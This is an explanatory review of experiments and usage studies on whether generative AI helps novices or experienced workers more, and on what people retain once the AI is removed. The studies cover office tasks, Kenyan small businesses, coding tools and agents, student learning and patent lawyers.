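The first experiments with ChatGPT had found the same pattern. In 2023, Noy and Zhang gave writing tasks to 444 college-educated professionals. According to Cruces and colleagues, ChatGPT raised the quality of their work by about 0.45 standard deviations and made them considerably faster, and the weaker writers gained more. The result is now mainly of historical interest because the model and how people use it have changed so much.

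### Education gaps in Argentina

Cruces and colleagues then ran their own experiment, with a much newer model and a mix of people that no single employer would hire. In late 2025 they recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina, aged 25 to 45. Of these, 520 had finished high school but had either not started higher education or completed less than half of a course. The other 654 had more education.

Each participant received an email from a fictional boss about a problem at a cafeteria, a food-delivery service or an appliance shop, along with a report that included a chart and a table. They had to reply with a diagnosis and a plan. A randomly chosen group could consult an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which already had the report. An AI model marked the replies against a fixed set of criteria, and two economics students who marked a tenth of them by hand gave similar scores.

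Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less educated group. The assistant raised the more educated group's scores by 0.834 standard deviations and the less educated group's by 1.242, which reduced the gap to 0.139, about a quarter of its original size. Less educated people with the assistant did far better than more educated people without it. Both their diagnoses and their prose improved. About 13% of the people who were supposed to work without AI seem to have used it secretly, so the true effects are probably somewhat larger.

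Immediately after the task, participants had to explain the cause of the problem to the boss and answer two multiple-choice questions without the AI assistant. Less educated people who had used AI scored 0.171 standard deviations higher than those who had not. The more educated gained only 0.071, which could be due to chance. The gap between the more and less educated was 0.200 among people who had been given AI, compared with 0.300 among those who had not.

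Using AI did no harm on average and helped less educated people a little. But the questions were about the problem people had worked on minutes earlier, so anyone who remembered the assistant's answer could do well. Cruces and colleagues therefore avoid the word "learning" and say only that some of the gain carried over.

Effort seems to have mattered more when people no longer had the AI. Among those who relied heavily on the assistant, people who spent longer than the typical participant did no better on the task than those who hurried, but scored about 0.67 standard deviations higher on the follow-up questions. The researchers didn't assign people to work quickly or slowly, however, and conscientious people may both take longer and remember more.

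The chat records help explain why a gap remained. Both groups sent about three messages, and two-thirds of people simply asked for a draft. The more educated gave more detailed instructions, while the less educated were 10 percentage points more likely to paste the assistant's text into their answer unchanged.

Even the less educated group had about ten years' work experience, so these were not junior workers. But young graduates may find it harder to justify a higher salary if someone without a degree can do almost as well with AI. However, most professional jobs require a good deal of knowledge about a particular firm or industry, and this task required none.

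### Kenya: the same advice, different choices

AI advice had the opposite effect among small-business owners in Kenya. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) studied 640 of them, with businesses ranging from fast-food joints to poultry farms. A randomly chosen group received a WhatsApp assistant built on GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023. The assistant answered each question with three to five suggestions. The other owners received standard business guides, which hardly anyone used.

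On average, the assistant had no detectable effect on revenue and profit. In the published version of the study, owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with it, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have done over 15% better. The second figure is less certain than the first, but the assistant clearly affected the two groups differently.

Stronger and weaker business owners asked the AI similar questions, received similar suggestions and were about equally likely to act on them, but they chose different suggestions. The weaker owners tended to cut prices and buy advertising, which can lose money if the business has some other problem. The stronger owners picked changes that suited their business, such as a new car-wash detergent that customers wanted or another source of power during blackouts. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide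 Isn't Who Uses It Most* gives the example of an owner who added gaming accessories to an internet café.

The typical owner was 26 and had been in business for only a year, so this was mostly a trial of beginners. It compares beginners who were already doing well with beginners who weren't, so it gives little evidence on whether AI helps juniors more than seniors. It does show that AI can make some beginners worse at their work, which none of the office trials had found.

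### Experienced developers

People who know their work very well can also become less productive when they use AI. Joel Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe a trial that METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, ran between February and June 2025. The 16 participants developed widely used open-source software and had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers then decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Because the developers defined the tasks in advance, they couldn't appear more productive by splitting the work into smaller pieces, as they could in trials that count completed tasks.

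Most of the developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster.

Screen recordings show that the developers spent less time writing code and more time writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They said the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about their projects, and it slowed them most on the tasks they knew best. Becker and his METR colleagues add that AI could still speed up people working on unfamiliar code, as new recruits do. The trial included no juniors, so it can't show that beginners would have gained, but its result fits with the lack of improvement among the best support workers.

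The slowdown result is now out of date. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools, including coding agents, which carry out many steps of a programming task from one instruction. Ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less. Both results are compatible with no effect, but METR thinks the true gains were probably larger. This is because many developers who didn't want to work without AI refused to take part, and 30 to 50% of participants left some tasks out of the study for the same reason.

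People's own estimates of how much AI helps them can't replace a trial. In a separate survey by METR (2026), 349 technical workers estimated that AI increased the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded, and said they worked three times as fast. METR's staff, who knew how wrong the developers' estimates in the first trial had been, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

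### Which tasks favour beginners

The trials tested very different generations of AI, and none used a model released in 2026.

| Trial | AI tested | Newer or weaker workers | Experienced or stronger workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, customer support | GPT-3, 2020–21 | 36% more problems solved per hour | No significant change |
| Copilot trials, described by Walsh | Early GitHub Copilot | 27–39% more tasks | 8–13% more tasks |
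| Cruces and colleagues, business problem | GPT-4.1, 2025 | Score up 1.24 standard deviations (less educated) | Score up 0.83 (more educated) |
| Otis and colleagues, small businesses | GPT-4, 2023 | Nearly 10% worse | Perhaps over 15% better |
| Joel Becker and colleagues, software | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, early 2025 | Not tested | Tasks took 19% longer |
| METR, software | Coding tools of late 2025 | Not tested | Tasks took 4–18% less time, uncertain |

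The kind of work is a more likely explanation for the pattern than differences between models. The weaker Kenyan owners did worse with AI even though their model was much better than the one that helped new support workers.

Dang and Nguyen (2026) argue in *Verified, not generated* that AI helps weaker users most when they don't have to judge its output. They call the expertise needed to judge it the "judgement burden". In customer support, the developers took on much of this burden by training the model on successful chats, and the tool made no suggestion when it had too little data. In Kenya, the owner had to sort good advice from bad herself. The idea also fits an experiment with management consultants, in which AI helped with tasks it could do well but made wrong answers more likely on one it couldn't.

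Dang and Nguyen looked for this effect in a first-year economics course at a British university, where a tutor checked AI-generated study materials before students saw them. About three-quarters of the average gain in marks came from the bottom fifth of the mark distribution. But no group received unchecked materials, so weaker students might have gained as much without the tutor's checks.

It also helps if someone has already found the best way to do the task. Thousands of customers have had the same trouble logging in, and a model can learn what worked. But there is no record of the right menu for a particular café in Nairobi, or of why a developer wrote a piece of code in an odd way five years ago.

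Quick feedback probably matters more for learning than for immediate output. A support worker who tries an unfamiliar phrase can see how the customer reacts, which may be why workers who followed the AI's suggestions did better during AI outages. A business owner who cuts her prices has to wait weeks to learn whether it was a mistake. In Argentina, participants received no feedback during the task, but the less educated still gained the most while they had the assistant.

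The ability to judge AI output may depend on more than knowing the subject. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) describes an experiment in which people comparable to early-career professionals studied a technical subject with or without AI. Skill in questioning the model and in filtering and checking its answers predicted who gained from AI, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People who lacked that skill gained little or even did worse. If judging AI output is partly a separate skill, firms might be able to teach some of it to juniors directly.

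Much junior professional work falls somewhere between answering support chats and running a shop in Kenya. AI can quickly help a new associate come close to producing a standard lease summary, but if she and the software both miss a clause, it may not cause trouble until years after the sale.

The conditions that favour beginners also make them easier to replace. If a task has a known best answer and the output needs little judgment, a firm may not need a person to do it. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond calculate that the software company could have answered the same number of questions with 12% fewer hours of work. They had no data on the company's later hiring, and they point out that such a firm could either hire more novices or invest in AI that replaces them.

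## Usage records from coding tools: whether novices still gain most

Most of the trials that found larger gains for beginners tested tools that suggest the next reply or the next few lines of code. Since early 2025, many software developers have also handed whole tasks to coding agents. Records of AI tool use cover far more workers than the trials and give less reason to think AI helps novices most. In three large studies of such records, experienced people did better with AI. A fourth found the largest percentage gains among developers who had been least active, but these developers weren't necessarily beginners.

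### Heavier use without more output

In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) studied code on GitHub, a website where developers store and share their work. They collected more than 30 million contributions that 160,097 developers made to public projects in the programming language Python between 2019 and 2024. Of these developers, 100,097 were in the United States and the rest were in China, France, Germany, India and Russia.

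Developers rarely label the code that AI wrote for them, so the researchers trained a classifier to recognize it. For human examples, they mostly used functions (short, self-contained pieces of a program) from 2018, before AI models could write them. One language model then described each function in plain English, and a second wrote a new function from the description. This produced pairs of functions that did roughly the same job, one written by a person and one by AI. Given a human-written function and an AI-written one, the classifier rates the second as more likely to be AI-written about 96% of the time. It is somewhat less accurate on code from newer models and from real conversations with AI.

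By the end of 2024, AI wrote about 29% of American developers' Python functions. Developers who had just joined GitHub used it for 37% of their code, while the most experienced used it for 27%.

The researchers estimated the effect on output by comparing each developer's work across quarters, adjusting for trends that affected everyone. Moving from no AI use to the 29% average was associated with a 3.6% rise in commits, the sets of changes that developers save as they work. Senior developers accounted for all of this gain. Their commits rose by 6.2%, while early-career developers showed no statistically significant change. Only senior developers began using new combinations of libraries, which are packages of ready-made code for jobs such as drawing charts.

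This is the opposite of what Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) found in the company trials of Copilot, where less experienced developers gained more. But juniors on GitHub may still have benefited from AI. The classifier makes mistakes, and random errors in measuring AI use make AI's effect look smaller than it is. When Daniotti and colleagues corrected for this, their estimates rose substantially. The same errors could hide a modest gain for juniors. Commit counts also don't measure quality, so a junior who commits as often as before may be writing better or worse code.

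### Experience and coding agents

These data end just before coding agents came into wide use. Cursor, the code editor most developers used in METR's first trial, introduced its agent in November 2024. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied that agent. His study covered 86,665 developers in 1,000 organizations, according to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*

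To measure the effect on output, Sarkar compared 24 organizations with eight others. Cursor's president, Schulz, explains in *The productivity impact of coding agents* that the 24 already used Cursor before the agent came out, while the eight didn't use it during the study. After the agent became Cursor's default way of generating code, the 24 organizations merged 39% more changes into their software each week, relative to the trend in the other eight. They were no more likely to undo those changes over the next six months.

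The 39% is for whole organizations, so we can't tell from it whether juniors or seniors produced the extra work. Sarkar also looked at how often individual developers accepted the agent's code. Those with 6.6 more years of experience (one standard deviation) accepted it 6% more often. If a developer with average experience accepted 50 of every 100 changes, a colleague with 6.6 more years would accept 53. The difference remained after accounting for role, industry and seniority.

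With autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, less experienced developers accepted more, the reverse of the pattern with the agent. This difference within one product is the best evidence in these studies that the type of tool matters. A developer can judge a suggested line at a glance, but has to describe the whole task clearly to an agent and spend longer checking its work. Experienced developers were slightly more likely to begin with a plan, and people who planned first accepted more of the agent's code.

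People may accept more code because it is better or because they check it less carefully. Designers accepted the agent's code 14% more often than engineers did, and they are probably not better at spotting bugs. Schulz suggests that experienced developers may be more skilled at using agents, more confident in their ability to evaluate the code, or working on better-defined tasks. He gives no evidence to choose between these theories.

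Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to measuring whether people got what they wanted. It covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model rated the user's expertise in each transcript on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they corrected Claude more often than it corrected them.

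The rating describes a person's expertise in the task, not her career or her ability to code. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she knows exactly which rules a script must follow to reconcile the accounts. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner.

The model also judged whether each person had achieved their goal. A session counted as a verified success only if the transcript also contained firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's confirmation. Novices reached this standard in 15% of sessions, compared with 28 to 33% for people at the intermediate level and above. The sessions compared involved the same subject and kind of work, had similar estimated value, took place in the same month, and came from people in the same broad occupational group. On a looser measure that includes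 partial success, the rates were 77% for novices and 91 to 92% for the intermediate level and above.

Novices were also more likely to give up when a session ran into trouble, such as an error or a failed test. They abandoned 19% of these sessions without writing any code, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else. Experts reached a verified success in 15% of their troubled sessions, and novices in only 4%. The difference may understate the value of expertise, because the experts' troubled sessions were worth about twice as much and were probably harder.

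The evidence for both expertise and success comes from the same transcript, so a user may look like a novice because her session went badly and Claude kept correcting her. Comparing similar tasks doesn't remove this problem. Anthropic also can't tell whether anyone used the code afterwards. It sells Claude Code, so it benefits if people believe that agents make workers' knowledge more valuable instead of replacing it. Sarkar's result makes the general pattern more credible because it relies on years of work experience, not on a reading of how each session went.

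### How much expertise is enough

The rate of verified success is about 13 percentage points higher for intermediates than for novices, and only about five points higher for experts than for intermediates. If expertise causes these differences, a modest amount of training could be enough for a junior to use an agent nearly as well as a senior colleague, which would lower the cost of training in Becker's equation.

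It is hard to say how modest the gains from training are, because Anthropic compared different people and didn't follow anyone through training. An intermediate rating might reflect a two-week course or three years on the job. The ratings also mostly reflect knowledge of the problem, so a junior accountant might gain more from learning how to reconcile accounts than from a course on writing instructions for Claude.

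The same records are less encouraging for people training to be programmers. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other occupations. If a coding background makes so little difference, an accountant may use an agent to write a small program instead of waiting for a junior developer to do it.

Practice with the tool may also matter less than expected. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examined developers who started using Claude Code within three weeks of its release. The tool's effect on their output declined and then levelled off, but rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5. There was no similar rise among early users of Copilot's autocomplete, which kept the same underlying model throughout the study. The researchers conclude that the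 growing gains came mainly from better models, not from developers learning to use them.

### Less active does not mean less experienced

Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers as they adopted three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that complete tasks alone. They combined public GitHub activity with Microsoft's confidential records of who used Copilot. Developers who appear not to use AI may be using it privately, so the researchers compared each adopter with a similar developer in the same week of the previous year.

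About five to seven months after adoption, autocomplete had raised the number of commits by 36%. Agents that work alongside the developer added another 109 percentage points, and agents that work alone added a further 34, for a total gain of roughly 180%.

People often adopt a tool just as they start a busy project, which could exaggerate these gains. To check, the researchers repeated the analysis for two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect. Developers who adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, made 23% more commits in the long run. Even if that entire increase came from the timing of busy projects, a bias of that size would explain only a small part of the gain from agents.

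The least active quarter of developers had the largest percentage gain when they began using agents that worked alongside them. Their commits rose by 217%, compared with 62% for the most active quarter. This resembles the larger gains for beginners in the company trials, but the study measured activity by weekly commits to public projects before a developer adopted the tool. A senior engineer who works on her employer's private code and fixes a public project once a month would count among the least active, and a student who saves her coursework to a public project 20 times a week among the most active. The study doesn't compare developers by years of experience.

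The percentage gains are also measured from very different baselines. The least active quarter had averaged 0.4 commits a week, so a 217% rise adds less than one commit a week. The most active quarter had averaged 20.7, so a 62% rise adds about 13.

The headline gains have a similar problem because each is an average of individual developers' percentage gains. Demirer and colleagues give the example of one developer who goes from 1 commit to 2 and another who goes from 100 to 110. Their average gain is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits.

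### Code written and software released

AI has increased the amount of code much more than the number of finished products. For all three generations of tools combined, commits rose by 180%, but the number of projects developers worked on rose by 50%, and releases, the packaged versions that users can install, rose by 30%. With autocomplete alone, developers changed 228% more lines of code but produced only 10% more releases.

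The researchers explain this with a model in which each stage of production needs both the output of the previous stage and further work, such as reviewing code or deciding what to include. If AI multiplies one stage's output by A and the work done at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output is multiplied by:

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how much the next stage depends on what it receives from the previous one, and σ measures how easily more of that material can replace human effort. For autocomplete, the best fit is θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. Lines increased by 228%, so A is 3.28. The formula then predicts that developers will change 54% more files, close to the actual 51%. After four more steps, through commits, proposed changes and projects, it predicts 9% more releases, compared with the actual 10%.

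The researchers chose the two values to fit these results, so the close match doesn't test the model. If those values are right, even an unlimited supply of code would raise output at the next stage by only 59% if people did no more reviewing. Agents have done better than the autocomplete figures would predict, probably because they also help with some of the later stages.

If juniors mostly write code and seniors mostly review it, a tool that speeds up writing makes juniors look more productive but adds to the seniors' workload. Training juniors to review and test code could therefore be worth more to a firm than training them to generate more of it.

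Customers may not want all the extra software either. The number of new apps in Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of user ratings that new apps received in their first three months did not increase. Total use of new Android apps and Chrome extensions didn't increase either. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps are poor or people just haven't found them, and they have no data on software that companies build for their own use.

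Code quality is another concern. *Agentic Much?* (2026) describes research on open-source projects that adopted Cursor. Development sped up in the first two months, but over time the projects accumulated more complex code and more warnings from automated checks. This is compatible with Sarkar's finding that organizations undid no more changes than before, because code can be hard to maintain without being bad enough to remove.

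### Why the trials and usage records differ

Only one of these studies directly contradicts the trials on whether less experienced developers gain more from AI.

| Study | AI tool | Measure of experience | Outcome | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Autocomplete | Time at the company and job level | Tasks completed | Less experienced developers gained more |
| Daniotti and colleagues | Any AI, up to 2024 | Years on GitHub | Commits | Only seniors had a clear gain |
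| Sarkar | Cursor's agent | Years of work | Share of AI code accepted | More experienced developers accepted more |
| Anthropic | Claude Code | An AI model's rating | Verified success | Intermediates and experts succeeded more |
| Demirer and colleagues | Autocomplete and agents | None; earlier activity instead | Commits | Less active developers gained more in percentage terms |

Anthropic measured how well people did with an agent, not how much the agent improved their results. A novice who succeeds 15% of the time with Claude Code might have had no chance of writing the program without it, in which case she could have gained as much as an expert or more. In the Argentine experiment, the less educated gained more but still scored lower. Sarkar's acceptance rates don't measure improvement either. But firms deciding whom to hire care about what each person can do with the tool, so these results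 still count against novices.

The study by Daniotti and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the trials. Almost all of its data predate the release of agents, so differences between the samples are a more likely explanation. The juniors in the company trials had assigned work and colleagues to ask for help, while newcomers to GitHub can be students or hobbyists. Developers on GitHub also chose when to use AI, and a busy or difficult quarter could affect both how much they used it and how much they produced.

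Daniotti and colleagues tested two reasons why their overall gain was smaller than in the trials. They found little evidence that AI helps only above a certain level of use, but measurement error seems to explain part of the difference. Neither test explains why seniors gained more than juniors. The researchers suggest that seniors understand AI-generated code faster and notice more of its mistakes, which fits Dang and Nguyen's argument about the burden of judging AI output. They didn't test this directly but cite another study in which senior developers with AI spent less time on coordination and more on coding.

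A better test would give coding agents to randomly chosen juniors and seniors at the same company, then measure the working software each group delivered and the time colleagues spent reviewing it. None of the four usage studies could do this.

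## Experiments on learning: what people can do once the AI is removed

A junior developer who delivers working software with a coding agent may not understand it, and usage records don't show whether she does. Her employer will find out when she later has to supervise the agents and catch their mistakes. To test whether people have learned anything, researchers usually take the AI away and measure unassisted performance, or what a person can do alone. The workplace trials were mildly encouraging, since support workers stayed fast during AI outages and less educated Argentines did slightly better on follow-up questions. In some experiments designed to measure learning, people who had used AI knew more afterwards, and in others they knew less.

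### Learning a new programming library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to write two short programs with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Trio lets a program do several things at once, such as printing a timer while other functions run. Half the programmers could consult a chat assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete solution on request. The other half had only the instructions and web search. The researchers told both groups to work as fast as possible within 35 minutes, then gave them a quiz without AI.

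People who had used AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those who had not, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. In the paper, the gap is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but a difference that small could be due to chance.

The gap was widest on questions about finding and fixing errors. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors and had to fix them, while the typical AI user ran into one. Some of these errors are hard to fix without understanding how Trio works, which is what the quiz tested.

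Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years, and only four had three years' experience or less. They already knew how to program but were new to Trio. The result therefore applies to anyone learning something new at work, but it may not carry over to a recruit who is also still learning the basics.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six patterns.

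| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
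| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69% on the quiz, roughly the same as the programmers who had no AI, and took about as long. An employer would have neither gained nor lost from their use of AI that day. Only the people who handed the whole task to the AI were clearly faster, and they learned much less. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference to quiz scores.

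### Why the patterns don't prove cause

Because the participants chose how to use the assistant, the experiment doesn't show that juniors who ask for explanations will learn as much as they would without AI. A strong programmer may ask a good question about Trio because she already understands most of it, while someone who is lost may just ask for the answer.

Suppose the stronger half of the programmers would have scored 80% without AI and the weaker half 54%, for an average of 67%. If the stronger half were the ones who asked for explanations, their 69% would be 11 points below what they could have scored, even though it looks like no loss compared with the 67% average.

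A larger set of experiments shows how much this kind of selection can matter. For *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 Americans online to solve fraction problems or answer reading questions. One group had an assistant built on GPT-5 that had each solution in advance, so participants could get it by typing "answer?" The researchers removed the assistant without warning for the last three problems.

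In the better of the two fractions experiments, people who had used the assistant mainly for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the 77% solved by the group that never had AI. These groups had done about equally well on a short test at the start.

But 37 people said they had ignored the assistant altogether, and they solved 89%. They had practised in the same way as the group without AI and still did 12 points better. Ignoring the assistant could not itself have improved their fractions, so they must have been more able or more determined than the starting test could detect, or lucky. This gap, which came from selection or luck alone, is as large as the gap between those who asked for answers and the group without AI.

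### Giving up sooner

Comparing everyone offered AI with everyone denied it avoids this problem, because Liu and colleagues assigned people to those groups at random. In that experiment, the AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the other group solved 77%. In the reading experiment, the figures were 76% and 89%.

An earlier fractions experiment found a 17-point gap, but that figure overstates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, and weak participants in the AI group could reach three by copying answers. When the researchers instead screened everyone with a test before introducing the AI, the gap fell to six points.

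Liu and colleagues also counted how often people skipped a problem, which they treat as giving up. After losing the assistant, people skipped 8% of the reading questions, compared with 1% in the group that never had it. In the better fractions experiment, the rates were 10% and 7%, a difference that could be chance. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that instant answers make ordinary effort feel slow and that people who never struggle alone don't find out what they are capable of.

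Participants earned a few dollars whether or not their answers were right, so they had little reason to persist with fractions once the AI that had been doing them was removed. A junior lawyer has much more reason to persist with a memo that her supervising partner will read. The experiments also ended within minutes of the AI's removal, so participants may have recovered their patience soon afterwards.

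### Giving hints instead of answers

Researchers can avoid the selection problem by changing the chatbot instead of relying on what people choose to ask it. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues did this in a trial with about a thousand high-school mathematics students, published in 2025, that used the much older GPT-4. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) summarizes the results. Students with a plain chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but then 17% worse on an exam they took alone. Other students used the same model, instructed to give hints instead of solutions. They did 127% better in practice and showed no detectable loss on the exam.

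This trial is stronger evidence than the six patterns because it assigned chatbots to students at random. It doesn't prove that hints preserve learning completely, since it may have missed a loss. The hints also didn't improve exam results, despite the huge improvement during practice. Fan adds that the trial randomized the software but not how students used it, and someone can read hints as passively as answers.

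More effort by the learner isn't always better either. Fan describes a trial with 329 students in which some received direct advice on their work and others received only questions prompting them to reflect. The students given advice had roughly three times the odds of revising their work. A beginner who doesn't know what is wrong with her draft may not be able to improve it if the software only asks her what she thinks of it.

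### Students who learned more with AI

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that an ordinary chatbot can improve unaided test scores. In spring 2025 they asked 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont to study and write an essay about an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR). Everyone could use Google, Wikipedia and the library's website. A randomly chosen group could also use AI, and about two-thirds of that group used the ChatGPT accounts the researchers provided.

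Students without AI then answered 56% of the questions correctly, up from 31% before they studied. Those allowed to use AI scored about 7 percentage points higher, or 0.28 standard deviations. The researchers retested everyone without warning about a week later. The advantage had fallen to about 4 points, or 0.21 standard deviations, and was no longer quite statistically significant.

Some of the immediate gain may have come from cheating. Students in the AI group were more likely to admit breaking the rules during the first test, and excluding everyone who admitted it lowers the gain to 0.15 standard deviations. Cheating is less of a concern for the delayed test, because neither supervisors nor students reported any.

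Law students also did better after losing access to AI if they had used it early in the process, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* The randomized trial involved about 100 students at the University of Minnesota, and its tasks included writing a memo that drew together the law from a packet of materials. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, attributes the improvement to a better understanding of the legal framework. Minnesota Law Magazine's *Research Insights* (2026) cautions that the tasks were more structured than much real legal work and that AI may do harm when it replaces careful reasoning altogether.

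### Why the programmers lost and the students gained

Asking for explanations can't fully account for the difference between the two groups. Shen and Tamkin could observe how 25 of the programmers used AI, and 21 of them (84%) asked for at least one explanation, compared with 56% of the Middlebury students who were allowed AI. But 16 of the 25 programmers (64%) also had the assistant write code, while only 29% of the students had it draft text.

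The results also depend on what each test measured. Contractor and Reyes's main test consisted of multiple-choice questions about the topic, and a student can learn about CRISPR without writing every sentence of an essay about it. Students with AI spent less time writing and used the time saved to read and look things up, which taught them what the test covered. In the Trio experiment, the assistant took over getting the code to run and finding out why it didn't, which was the work that prepared people for the quiz.

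The experiments also gave participants different instructions and incentives. Shen and Tamkin paid a flat fee and asked participants to work quickly, while Contractor and Reyes gave students lottery tickets for correct answers and better essays. An office with a deadline is probably more like Shen and Tamkin's experiment.

Even at Middlebury, students who had AI write for them lost their advantage within a week, while those who used it as a tutor kept theirs. Like the programmers, these students chose how to use AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

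Using AI can also leave people's knowledge largely unchanged. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave some of 573 management consultants ChatGPT and training in how to use it for data-science tasks outside their expertise. These consultants outperformed colleagues without ChatGPT, but not expert data scientists. When they later answered technical questions without ChatGPT, there was no evidence that they knew more than the others. The researchers compare the tool to an exoskeleton, which supports the body only while worn.

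Contractor and Reyes combined 14 other studies and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, so the experiments as a whole don't support the view that AI usually harms learning. But a law firm can't conclude much from an average across such different tasks. It would need to know whether AI is taking over work its juniors learn from.

### Time spent thinking alone

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) examined whether learning depends on how often people ask for help or how long they think before asking. They randomly assigned 124 adults with degrees to three groups and gave them a series of puzzles in which five clues determine the order of six objects. During a 20-minute middle phase, two of the groups could press a button to have a simulated AI, which was always right, reveal the position of one object. They lost a fraction of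 a point for each press, and one group lost nearly twice as much per press as the other. Everyone worked alone before and after this phase.

All three groups improved. The number of objects people placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 without help, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help. We would expect this order if help displaces practice, but the differences are small and could easily be due to chance. The groups were equally accurate at the end, but people who had been able to buy cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who never had help.

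Wu and colleagues then estimated what predicted each person's improvement:

change in skill = 0.67 − 0.53 × initial ability + 0.13 × share of time spent working alone

Initial ability and time alone are both measured relative to the average participant. The negative sign on ability means that weaker participants improved more. Time alone is how long a person worked on each puzzle before first asking for help, or the whole time if she never asked. Each extra minute alone, out of the 20, was associated with 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers later on. The number of requests did not predict either. So among people who asked for help equally often, those who worked longer before first asking tended to learn more.

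The estimate for time alone is only just distinguishable from zero. Participants also chose how long to think, so the result may reflect more patient people learning more. A trial could test this by locking the help button for a randomly chosen group during the first two minutes of each puzzle.

When Wu and colleagues used people's performance in the middle phase of the puzzle experiment to predict how they would do alone, the predictions were too high for those who had used the AI and too low for those who hadn't. Managers could misjudge juniors in the same way, for example by promoting associates on the quality of their AI-assisted drafts.

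### Three months in patent law firms

The experiments with programming, fractions, reading, essays and puzzles each exposed people to AI for less than an hour. The best evidence on professionals over a longer period comes from a three-month randomized trial with 133 working American patent lawyers. In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) gave some of the lawyers an AI tool for drafting. According to the trial's registration, Autor's *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, these lawyers would also be trained to use the tool, so the results reflect the combined effect of the tool and the training.

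In *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, Nordqvist (2026) found that drafts written with AI were 0.34 standard deviations better after 10 days and 0.38 better after 90. Independent lawyers scored the drafts without knowing who had used AI. Lawyers with less than seven years' experience gained more than their seniors, as beginners did in many of the workplace trials.

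After 90 days, everyone also reviewed and marked up a patent draft without AI. Senior lawyers who had used the tool scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than seniors who hadn't, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 67th percentile. Juniors who had used it did no better on average than other juniors. In *Does better work always mean better workers?*, a Google Research summary of the results, Autor and Rodchenko add that the juniors' scores split, with more strong and more weak results.

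AI narrowed the gap between juniors and seniors while they were using it but widened the gap in what they could do alone. A senior lawyer may learn from the tool because she can tell which of its suggestions are good. Speaking to Fortune, Autor warned young professionals about "the illusion of competence" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*).

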